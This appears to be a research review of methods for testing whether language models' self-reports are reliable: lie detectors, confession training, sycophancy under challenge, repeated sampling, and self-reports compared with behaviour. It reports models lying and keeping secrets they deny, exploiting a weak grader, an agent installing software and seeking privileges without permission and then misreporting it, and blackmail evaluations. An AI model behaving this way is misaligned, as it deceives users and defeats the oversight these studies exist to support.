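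*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a way to measure how a model's first answer influences its next one. The experimenter asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, writes the model's answer for it, and then asks a second question about chess. The "yes" and "no" versions of the conversation differ by a single token, so any difference in the second answer must come from the first.

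Long chains of questions can still catch contradictions. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) borrowed the idea from police interrogation to test chatbots that play a human character. They asked each character 50 questions, most based on its earlier replies, and then repeated the opening ones. None of the eight groups of characters was as consistent overall as the 63 human participants. The score also penalised evasion, because a character that always said "I don't know" would never contradict itself. A contradiction is enough to expose a fault in an invented biography, but a false account of reasoning may not contain any contradictions.

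Alternatively, the questioner can ask each follow-up in a separate copy of the conversation, starting from the original answer each time. One copy continues with "How do you know?" and another with "Could you be wrong?". Each copy contains only the question, the answer and one follow-up, so the model cannot adjust its replies to fit one another. It can still give the reply that a follow-up's wording suggests, although comparing the copies may reveal this.

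A questioner can also ask each of a fixed set of questions in a separate branch, so that the model doesn't see the other questions or replies, and score the replies together. No single reply has to be true, because the score comes from applying a statistical rule to the whole pattern. However, the score may reflect some other habit of the model instead of what the questioner wants to measure. In any of these arrangements, asking for a reason may also lead the model to invent a cause that fits the answer it can see.

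### Perez and Long's protocol

For questions about states such as pain, Perez and Long proposed a protocol that they did not run as an experiment. It combines several kinds of question:

- **Many wordings.** If a model answers no to "Can you feel pain?" and yes to "Are you able to feel pain?", neither reply is good evidence.
- **Leading questions in both directions.** The questioner asks both "You're conscious, right?" and "You're not conscious, right?"
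- **Open questions.** Asking what the model would like to talk about shows whether it raises the subject without prompting.
- **Probes.** After a reply, the questioner asks "What do you mean by that?" and "How do you know that?"
- **Counterevidence.** The questioner shows the model apparent evidence against its report, or past conversations in which it said the opposite, and compares how far this moves the report with how far similar evidence moves its other beliefs.

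A small example shows what the opposed leading questions add. Suppose someone puts each of them to a model 100 times, always in a fresh context. The model agrees that it is conscious 80 times and agrees that it is not conscious 70 times. Either result alone would look like a fairly firm opinion. The tendency to agree with the questioner is:

agreement bias = P(agrees | led towards yes) + P(agrees | led towards no) − 1

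Here the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.5. A model whose position did not depend on the lead would score 0, and one that always agreed would score 1. This model claimed to be conscious in 80 of the first 100 replies and 30 of the second 100, an average of 55 percent. The first wording alone made the model seem more confident than this because it tended to agree with the lead.

Huang and Zhang (2026) use the same sum in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* to measure how far models favour the word "yes". They warn that averaging over opposite wordings removes this bias completely only if the bias adds the same amount to both rates and neither rate is already at 0 or 100 percent. The questioner also has to score each reply by its meaning, because "No" in answer to "You're not conscious, right?" may mean either "No, I'm not" or "No, that's wrong".

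Passing this test shows that a model's answers are reliable but not that they are valid, because the model could have learned a stock denial. Perez and Long regard resistance to counterevidence as a possible sign of introspection, since people who stub a toe still believe they are in pain after hearing an argument that they aren't. But training could also make a model resist counterevidence without introspecting.

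Failing the test is not conclusive either. Perez and Long point out that a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" may well feel pain, even though its statements are poor evidence of whether it does.

Asking a model "How do you know that?" produces another self-report, which is open to the same doubts as the first. The question is most useful when the model replies with something it could not have done, as when Gemini claimed to have read its poem aloud.

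### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to lie about factual questions and then tried to detect the lies from what it said next. They counted a false answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under ordinary prompting. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when they asked "Did you just lie?", and it reaffirmed its lies in more than 80 percent of cases across various follow-ups, though nobody had told it to.

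They therefore wrote 48 yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the particular lie. Of these, 24 concerned lying in general, 10 were factual, and 14 had no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They added one question after the suspected lie, recorded the reply, reset the conversation, and repeated this for every question. A logistic regression then combined the replies:

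P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

Each *x* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights *w* and the constant *b* came from 1,792 examples of lies and honest answers.

The detector's scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was almost perfect on new questions put to GPT-3.5. It scored 0.76 when the model lied to achieve a goal, for instance as a salesperson hiding a phone's short battery life. It scored 0.42, worse than guessing, when the model gave a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, which is the kind of falsehood that most worries people who question models. Replacing each yes or no with the model's probabilities for the two words raised this score to 0.74.

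The detector's scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model would lie in later replies. The scores stayed low when Pacchiardi and colleagues attributed false answers to models that were behaving truthfully. The questions seem to have detected a disposition to continue lying, and the detector did not examine the earlier statement itself. Knowing about that disposition is useful, but it does not explain how the model arrived at its last answer.

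The detector also worked on most of the models that Pacchiardi and colleagues had trained to lie in answer to any question, scoring 0.94 or more on four versions of GPT-3. In later tests, the method did much worse when a model concealed one particular belief or behaviour. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first tried a version with 50 unrelated questions on 31 open-weight models prompted to lie about trivia. It worked better on the more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One, for example, learned to believe that the user was female but to deny knowing the user's gender. On these models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance.

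The unrelated questions again did little better than chance when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model keep the same secret about gender, so training was not the only reason for the drop. A model that denies one particular fact may not have the general tendency to lie that these questions detect.

Cooney and colleagues also asked "did you lie?" directly, but ignored the reply and used a probe to read the model's activations as it answered yes or no. They trained the probe on examples in which models told the truth, lied and confessed, or lied and kept up the lie. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the secret about gender came from a prompt, and its median across all the models trained to hide something was 0.65. A model's activations can therefore contain some sign of a lie that the model denies, but the sign is too weak to support confident claims about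 what a model believes.

Ordinary tasks sometimes revealed more than questions about honesty. The model with the secret about gender used feminine word forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but replied that it had no information when asked what it believed the user's gender to be. In new situations where gender was relevant, 78 percent of responses from the version built on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the gender it had learned, either in the reasoning or in the visible reply. Indirect questions like these work well for exposing withheld knowledge, provided the questioner already suspects what the model is withholding.

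### Asking a model to admit its errors

Some follow-ups ask the model to review its own answer for mistakes or omissions. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested this on two Qwen3 models that their Chinese developer had trained to censor political subjects. The models often made false statements about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 or the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the relevant knowledge.

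After a model had answered, the researchers asked it whether its last response contained any inaccurate or biased statements. Separately, they showed the model the same response as though another model had written it, and asked it to judge the accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model was fairly good at confessing, but confessed too often when its answer had been truthful. The 8-billion-parameter model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

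When the response appeared to be someone else's, the models judged it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. They could still recognise the falsehoods after the developer's training, and changing only the question was enough to get them to do so. Perhaps the models defended their own answers, or perhaps the confession continued a pattern of censorship set earlier in the conversation. Presenting the answer as someone else's works better, but it makes the task one of fact-checking a text, which an outsider with the same knowledge could do equally well. It reveals what the model knows about the subject without showing why it gave a false answer.

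Casademunt and colleagues also trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. This slightly improved the smaller model's judgement of its answers but not the larger one's. It had a much bigger effect on the answers themselves. Across ten attempts at each question, the smaller model stated 26 percent of the relevant facts before training and 73 percent afterwards. The training data did not contain these facts, so they must have come from the model. But even training on ordinary chat data made answers more truthful, so part of the gain may have come from weakening the censorship rather than from teaching honesty.

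OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report, or confession, about its last answer when a system message requests one. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a second model scored the report for honesty alone, and admitting a fault did not affect the reward for the main answer.

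In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put the numbers 12 and 18 after its sentences, but these counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement. This report is useful, but any reader could have found the error by counting the words.

On average, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8 percent if it broke them in half of cases, and 44 percent if it broke them in a tenth.

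Training clearly contributed to the result. In an experiment where the model learned to exploit a weak grader, its confessions became more accurate as training continued, until it admitted nearly every violation. The wording of the request may also have contributed, since it splits the review into subquestions by having the model list the instructions and check them one at a time. OpenAI compared the model with one trained without confessions, but its announcement gives no figures for that comparison or for the same request made before training. Without those figures, we can't tell how much of the 4.4 percent result came from the wording and how much from the training.

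### "Are you sure?"

The most familiar follow-up, a bare "are you sure?", gives the model no new information. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this question changed 46 percent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks. But a changed answer may be a correction, so the share of changes is weak evidence that the question did harm.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, separately counted answers that changed from right to wrong ("lost") and from wrong to right ("gained"). They gave four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning, then branched from each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!". The table shows these counts and how many answers were right at each point.

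| Model | Right at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2 lost, 7 gained) | 166 (14 lost, 11 gained) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72 lost, 6 gained) | 114 (30 lost, 11 gained) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9 lost, 10 gained) | 49 (93 lost, 11 gained) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (6 lost, 12 gained) | 77 (14 lost, 18 gained) |

GPT-5.2 lost half its accuracy when a follow-up expressed mild doubt about its answer, and much less when the follow-up flatly contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hurt more by the contradiction than by the doubt. A test that used only one of these follow-ups would have made one of the two models look dependable.

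In a third branch, Saadat and Nemzer asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. They added the rating to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13,795 points, which they take as a sign that it was more confident when it was right. But with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, it would have scored 13,800 by saying 100 every time. GPT-5.2 would have scored 6,600 that way but scored 8,543, so its ratings did tend to be higher for right answers. Yet it abandoned 72 correct answers when asked if it was sure.

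Whether a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives the condition under which a follow-up question raises accuracy: the model's initial accuracy, *a*, must be below c/(c + k), where *c* is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the fraction of correct answers it abandons. Based on Saadat and Nemzer's counts for "Are you sure?", this threshold is about 14 percent for GPT-5.2 and about 95 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The question would therefore help GPT-5.2 only where its accuracy was below about 14 percent, if *c* and *k* stayed the same.

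The effect of challenging a model's answer also depends on how long its reply can be. In three tests of Qwen models, *Room to Reconsider* found that a challenge lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.6 points when the model had only 96 tokens for its reply, and raised it by 3.8 to 5.7 points when it had 1,024. With more room, a model can work through the problem again, so a better second answer doesn't necessarily mean it knows more about how it reached the first.

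Huang and Zhang observed this difference in newer models. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to a challenge by visibly recalculating. Between 85 and 94 percent of those replies ended with the right answer, depending on the challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Haiku gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

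They also tested eleven models on 240 moral questions. A model may change its answer just because someone asks again, so they replayed every conversation without the challenge and subtracted the rate of change in that version. A user's opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini's answers by 38.1 percentage points, but a hedged expression of doubt moved them by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers moved by 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the doubt. In ten of the models, how far opinions moved a model was almost unrelated to how far doubts did (the average rank correlation was −0.01).

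A changed answer may mean that the model was already unsure before it was challenged. Huang and Zhang checked this by first drawing 21 answers to each question. When at least four of the 21 disagreed with the rest, challenges had an effect nearly 40 points greater than when all 21 agreed. *Who Flips?* (2026) similarly found that counterarguments changed answers about moral disputes and law more often than answers about mathematics.

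But the inference is unreliable for any single answer. An opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points even on questions where all 21 answers had agreed. Claude Opus 5 did not move, even on questions where its answers were divided, so its steadiness did not indicate certainty. Users also cannot rely on asking a model in advance whether it will change its answer, because Binder and colleagues found that models predicted this no better than outsiders did.

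### Asking for the cause

A questioner can find inconsistencies by comparing a model's replies, and can check withheld knowledge against the facts. But when the model explains what caused an answer, the conversation contains nothing to compare that explanation with.

Some of Huang and Zhang's other tests show how little a model needs to treat an answer as its own. They replaced the model's verdict on a moral question with one they had chosen. Even when nobody challenged this verdict, the models kept to it more often than they would have if each new answer were independent of the last. When the planted verdict was one the model rarely gave on its own, the model switched away from it only 53 percent as often as independence would predict, and about 40 percent as often if the verdict came with a written rationale. If someone then asked why the model reached this verdict, they would be asking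 about a decision it never made. The visible text would look like an ordinary conversation, and the model could give an equally plausible reason.

Separate follow-ups can also draw out different explanations of the same event, depending on how the question is framed. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident in which an AI agent installed software without permission and tried to gain further privileges. The agent first reported, unprompted, a technical failure caused by a missing piece of software. In a later structured debrief, it described a breach of policy. The paper recommends structured questioning because it brought out what the first report had left out. But questions about authorisation invite an answer about authorisation, and the agent could have produced the second account by rereading the record with those questions in mind. A fuller description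 of what the agent did helps an investigator, but it does not establish why the agent did it.

To find what caused an answer, the investigator has to change something that came before it, as the faithfulness tests did by adding or removing a user's suggestion.

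## The same question asked many times

Someone who cannot change what led to an answer can still ask the question again. If each repeat starts in a fresh context, the model cannot copy its earlier replies, and the replies differ mostly because of the random choice of words. They show how the model tends to answer that question at that temperature. At temperature zero the replies would be almost identical, so their agreement would mean very little.

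Each repetition needs a fresh context because a model's statements about itself can change what it does next. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour on a test of sycophancy. Models that had just described themselves as independent were less sycophantic while the description stayed in the context, but the effect disappeared when the test was run in a new session. In three of the eleven models, behaviour almost completely reversed between the same session and a new one.

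### What averaging removes

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives in to users' objections 40 percent of the time. Someone asks it how often it does this. Its answers vary from one context to the next with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and something in its training makes them 15 points too low on average. The standard error, which measures how far an average of *n* answers typically strays from the model's long-run average, is:

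standard error = standard deviation / √n

With 25 repeats, the standard error is 20/5, or 4 points. The average therefore settles near 25 percent, the model's long-run answer, and not near the true 40 percent. The typical distance from the truth combines the two kinds of error:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

| Repeats | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 25.0 points |
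| 4 | 10 points | 18.0 points |
| 25 | 4 points | 15.5 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 15.1 points |

Going from 25 repeats to 100 halves the standard error but barely changes the typical error. More repeats may even do harm, because a questioner who reports "25 percent, give or take 8" has ruled out the right answer, while a single reply would at least have looked unreliable.

A researcher who knows the size of a bias can correct for it. Suppose the researcher had measured how often the model showed several other habits, and the model's answers about those were 15 points too low too. The researcher could then add 15 points to its answer about this habit, but only if the bias were the same for this habit as for the others.

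### Wrong answers that agree

Repeating a question and taking the most common answer is a standard way to improve results in mathematics, under the name self-consistency. It relies on wrong answers scattering while right ones coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how far they scatter in two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

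C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to the problem and *nₐ* is how many of them give answer *a*. If a model gets a problem wrong five times, answering 17 three times, 21 once and 30 once, C is 6/20, or 0.3.

Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half their answers right, from 37 to 14 percent on average across the comparisons. So when a reasoning model's answers agree, they are usually right, but when the model is wrong, asking again is less likely to expose the error than it would be without reasoning.

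Althoubi describes two earlier results showing that agreement between answers can be badly misleading. Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen answers to each question and found that the model made some errors all fifteen times. A detector that looked for variation between answers scored 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.88 on errors that varied. Ding (2026) found that some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options. Shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the most common answer from 50 to 29 percent.

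Asking other models may not help. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that Ding also found the same confident errors in models from different companies. A more consistent model is not always safer, either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after accounting for their medical knowledge. Within any one model, consistency did not predict which concepts would lead to mistakes.

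### Reports of experience after a self-referential prompt

Researchers can check answers to mathematics problems, but repeats are harder to interpret when the question is whether the model is having an experience. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, asked seven commercial models about this 50 times under each of four conditions.

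Their main condition had two turns. The opening prompt, which did not mention consciousness, described a process intended to create a self-referential feedback loop. It told the model to "focus on any focus itself", to stay with the present state, and to "continuously feed output back into input". After the model replied, the second prompt asked "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?" in the current state of the interaction. Another model then judged whether the answer reported an experience.

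In the other conditions, the opening prompt asked for a history of the Roman Empire or for ideas about consciousness, or there was no opening prompt. Six of the seven models reported an experience in 66 to 100 percent of trials after the self-referential prompt, and in at most 2 percent of trials in any other condition. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience in every trial with the self-referential prompt, in every trial with no opening prompt, and in 82 percent of trials after writing about Rome.

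GPT-4o reported an experience in all 50 trials after the self-referential prompt and in none of the 50 trials without an opening prompt. The repeated trials show that the prompt reliably changes what GPT-4o says, but not whether it also changes a state that the answer describes.

Berg and colleagues looked for evidence on this inside another model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, which researchers label according to the text that triggers them. After giving the model the self-referential prompt, they asked whether it was conscious while suppressing or amplifying features associated with deception and role-play. The answer was yes in 96 percent of trials with these features suppressed and in 16 percent with them amplified. Suppression also produced more truthful answers than amplification on a test of common misconceptions.

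Amplifying the role-play features produced fewer claims of experience, when it should have produced more if the model were playing a part to please the user. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences. They do not claim that the models are conscious, and they acknowledge that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without internally representing this as role-play. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, thinks this is what happens. Such imitation would explain why the claims do not depend on the role-play features, but not why amplifying those features brings back the denials.

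Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested a similar prompt on three open-weight models, using 51 yes-or-no questions about sentience. The average probability of "yes" rose from 0.05 to 0.31 in Qwen3-32B, from 0.22 to 0.45 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.09 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the rise came from a few questions, including one about whether the model could attend to its own mental states, which is close to what the prompt had just told it to do.

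The prompt also made two of the models less likely to answer "yes" when the questions were about humans. The probability fell from 0.96 to 0.68 in Qwen and from 0.96 to 0.62 in Llama. Some of the change in the models' answers about themselves may therefore reflect general confusion.

Kaiser and Enderby also trained a classifier to detect from a model's activations whether it treats "yes" as the true answer. The training included runs in which they told the model to answer yes, or to answer no, regardless of the truth. For questions about the models' own sentience, the classifier's average probability hardly changed in Llama (0.20 before the prompt, 0.22 after) and fell in Qwen (0.11 to 0.05), although both models had become more likely to say yes. In GPT-OSS it rose from 0.15 to 0.27. These results give little support to the idea that the models' usual denials are lies. Kaiser and Enderby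 suggest that suppressing the deception features may give a model a new belief about itself rather than reveal one it was hiding. Because their models and questions differ from those in the 2025 study, their results are better evidence about what the reports mean than about how often the prompt produces them.

### How much the reports vary

A judge that sorts answers into yes and no hides any variation in what the models describe. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, measured that variation by asking a Gemini model twelve questions 30 times each, in fresh conversations at temperature 0.7. Four questions were about the model's experience and came after the self-referential prompt. Four were open philosophical questions, such as whether people have free will. The other four had checkable answers,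 such as a derivative and a proof that the square root of two is irrational.

A language model reduced each reply to a short claim, for example a position and a brief reason. Software then turned the claims into vectors and computed the cosine similarity of every pair, which is close to 1 for claims with nearly the same content. Thirty replies make 435 pairs. The instability of a question is:

instability = 1 − mean pairwise similarity

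| Questions | Mean instability | Range over the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, after the self-referential prompt | 0.343 | 0.295 to 0.384 |
| Open philosophical questions | 0.192 | 0.181 to 0.197 |
| Checkable questions | 0.105 | 0.063 to 0.187 |

The reports of experience varied most, and their scores did not overlap with those of either other group. Balani and Panda conclude that none of the three groups overlap, but a checkable question about computer code scored 0.187, above the 0.181 for free will. The model answered the code question correctly all 30 times, so the score must reflect differences in wording or method as well as differences of opinion.

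For the same reason, a score of 0.343 does not show that the model's answers varied on whether it had an experience. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported an experience in 96 percent of Berg and colleagues' trials, so a model can report one in almost every trial and still describe it in many ways. Balani and Panda say their design cannot distinguish an unsettled answer from one that can be phrased in more ways.

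The two groups of questions were also asked under different conditions. The questions about experience followed an opening reply that the model wrote anew in every conversation, so the 30 contexts differed, while the philosophical questions had no opening turn. Using one saved opening reply for all 30 conversations would show how much of the difference between the groups came from this variation. The ordering is based on four questions in each group, one family of models and one temperature, so it is a first measurement that others need to repeat.

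Berg and colleagues had used the same kind of similarity score to argue for agreement. They asked each of the seven models 20 times for five adjectives describing its current state. The average similarity was 0.657 after the self-referential prompt and 0.587 to 0.628 in the other conditions, which they took as a sign that different models settle into a shared state. On Balani and Panda's scale, a similarity of 0.657 is an instability of 0.343, exactly the figure they report as unstable. The match is a coincidence, since the two studies compared different texts with different software, but it shows that such a score means little without a suitable comparison. The models in the 2025 study may also have chosen similar adjectives because they had all just read the same instructions about focus and the present.

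### Where a steady answer comes from

A model can answer a question consistently when it is repeated in the same words, yet give the opposite answer when the wording changes. Šekrst asked the finished version of OLMo 2, a small model with about one billion parameters, a question about consciousness in several wordings and collected 25 answers to each.

| Wording | Claimed to be conscious | Denied it | Other |
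|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| The same, in one word and without hedging | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| Told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 | 0 |

Someone who used only the first wording would have concluded that the model had a settled view. Across the first and last wordings, the model denied being conscious in 29 of the 50 answers and said it was conscious in 21, so at most 29 can be right.

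Šekrst could trace the denials to a source because OLMo's developers publish their training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.3 times per billion tokens in text that closely matches the general text the model first learned from, and between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion in the example dialogues used for its later training. If those dialogues taught the model to deny being conscious, then its 23 denials share one source and should not count as 23 separate pieces of evidence. Šekrst draws the same conclusion about claims of consciousness that come from training.

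Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, found a similar pattern across many more models. They gave 41 models the same questionnaire about inner life twice, eight months apart. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.93, which would be high for a human personality test. In a second study, they compared 67 open-weight models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training increased agreement with statements about warmth, absorption and meaning in 62 of them.

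They also asked models to answer as a typical person would. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least willing to describe themselves as distressed or flawed averaged 0.19 agreement with statements about distress when answering for themselves, and 0.47 when simulating a person. These models could readily express more agreement, but consistently didn't when describing themselves. Training could in principle teach a model a true description of itself, but the model would repeat a false one just as consistently.

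### Steady self-descriptions and actual behaviour

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, directly tested whether models' consistent answers predict their behavior. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality questionnaires, which may not suit chatbots. Contreras wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviors, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. A statistical analysis grouped the items into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

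The models' scores were steady across runs, with correlations of 0.965 or more. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five traits. The average correlation between the self-reports and these ratings was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

More repeats would not have helped, because the standard correction for random variation in the self-reports, which divides the correlation by the square root of their reliability, leaves it at 0.09 (0.09/√0.965). Noise in the human ratings matters more, but even with that noise, a perfect self-report could have reached a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

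The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, where people's ratings were the most reliable and the self-reports' correlation with them was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. The self-reports came closest to succeeding on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, but the confidence interval included zero, and models that described themselves as wordy did not write noticeably longer replies.

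The form of the question mattered here too. Some items asked models to agree or disagree with a statement, and others to choose what they would do in a scenario. When both kinds covered the same tendencies, their rankings of the models were unrelated. Contreras allows that models may answer questionnaires in a way that does not carry over to ordinary chat. With only 25 models, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship for a single trait. Its average result is still strong evidence that a steady self-description can be a poor guide to behaviour.

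Checking the self-reports with another model could have hidden the problem. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by a panel of language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people.

### Steadiness as a measure of self-image

Some tests treat steadiness itself as the thing to measure. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, include a test of "self-image" in a large set of tests for language models. They adapted 52 questions from those that websites use to verify account holders, such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?", and asked each one in ten separate sessions. If *pₘ* is the share of sessions in which the model gives answer *m*, the score for a question is Simpson's index:

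score = Σ pₘ²

A model that answers "vanilla" all ten times scores 1. Seven vanilla answers, two chocolate and one strawberry score 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and ten different flavours score 0.1.

Li and colleagues regard a high score as a sign of a coherent self-image. But a language model has never tasted ice cream, so there is no fact for its answer to match, and it could score 1 by always producing the most common flavour in its training data. The model that guessed "apple" in three-quarters of its wrong answers about injected concepts would appear highly consistent on this test. The score also depends on temperature. Li and colleagues set it to 0.7 for models without reasoning, and a lower setting would raise the score without improving the model's self-knowledge.

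Among the 18 models, those with higher overall awareness scores tended to have lower self-image scores. Li and colleagues conclude that current training leaves self-image comparatively weak. Another possibility is that better models vary their answers more because nothing determines the right answer.

Repeated questions can also produce a consistent account of a model's own design. In *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, Khadangi (2026) asked six commercial models, in ten sessions each, to describe the limits of their present architecture and the one they would prefer. The prompts imagined an audience that included children and urged the model to be transparent, and later prompts asked for more detail and then a full diagram. The models kept returning to similar designs, with equations and exact dimensions, although the prompts gave them no new information about their architecture. When Khadangi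 removed the children from the prompt, the designs varied much more. Khadangi judged the similarity by reading the replies and does not report the number of comparison runs, so this is an illustration more than a measurement. Most of the ideas in these designs appear in published research, which is enough to explain why they recur.

### When agreement or disagreement is informative

Agreement between repeated answers is good evidence when wrong answers would probably have differed from one another. A long calculation can go wrong in many ways, so ten matching results deserve some trust, subject to Althoubi's warning about reasoning models. A yes-or-no question about consciousness has only two likely answers, and training may favour one of them, so agreement is weaker evidence there. It is stronger if the answer stays the same under opposed leading questions like Perez and Long's, when the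 options are shuffled, or when the framing is removed, though a stock reply could also stay the same in all of these cases.

The best way to rule out a stock reply is to vary the fact the model is asked about, as Lindsey did by injecting a concept in some trials and not in others. Repeats are valuable in that design because a model that detects a fifth of injections will usually miss the injection in a single trial and so appear unable to detect any. They also help limit the estimate of false reports. If a model makes none in 100 control trials, its true rate is probably below 3 percent, since a rate of 3 percent would produce that result only about one time in twenty.

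Disagreement is easier to use. If the fact is the same every time and the answers contradict one another, the share of correct answers cannot exceed the share of the most common answer. Split answers also suggest that the model will change its answer if challenged, as Huang and Zhang found with moral questions.

But different answers do not always conflict. If a model solves a problem again in each conversation and then explains how, it may use a different method each time, and all its explanations could be true. To test the explanation alone, the questioner has to keep one original answer and any reasoning that led to it, and ask about it in separate copies of the conversation. If the model reports in half the copies that an expert's opinion decided the answer, and in the other half that it played no part, both reports cannot be true, but the split does not show which is wrong.

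## Self-reports compared with measured behaviour

A model can describe itself the same way every time it is asked and still be wrong. A researcher can check a statement about how a model tends to behave by putting the model in many situations of the same kind and comparing how often it behaves that way with what the statement says.

Blandfort and Pawar did this with nine behavioural evaluations, fifteen ways of predicting the results, and twelve model entries from six AI labs. Six entries were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with reasoning on and off.

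Some of the evaluations used short exchanges to measure demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, factual accuracy, sycophancy, willingness to pick a wrong answer that earned more points, and lying under pressure. In others, the model acted as an agent with tools. One tested whether it would use a forbidden tool under pressure, and another whether it would resort to blackmail or worse when its goal was threatened. The last two used a simulated airline help desk to measure how often the model broke the airline's rules and how often it passed the customer to a human.

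### Scoring a forecast

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on each of 57 academic subjects. Whenever it answers correctly, the user insists that a different option is right. Each subject is one condition, and the measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. The model has to forecast this rate for each subject.

The main score is the correlation between the forecasts *f* and the measured rates *y*:

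r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The score is 1 if the forecasts rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates, and 0 if the two are unrelated. It does not measure errors in the overall level, so Blandfort and Pawar report those separately. For example, a model that forecast 10, 20 and 30 percent for three subjects would score 1 even if the measured rates were 30, 40 and 50 percent.

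Llama-3.3-70B forecast that it would give in 0 percent of the time in every subject. Identical forecasts cannot rank the subjects, so their correlation with its behaviour is counted as zero in the averages. When Llama saw the exact questions from the test, its forecasts correlated at 0.20 with its behaviour. Other models' average rate of giving in correlated at 0.37 with Llama's, and computing that average did not require asking Llama any questions.

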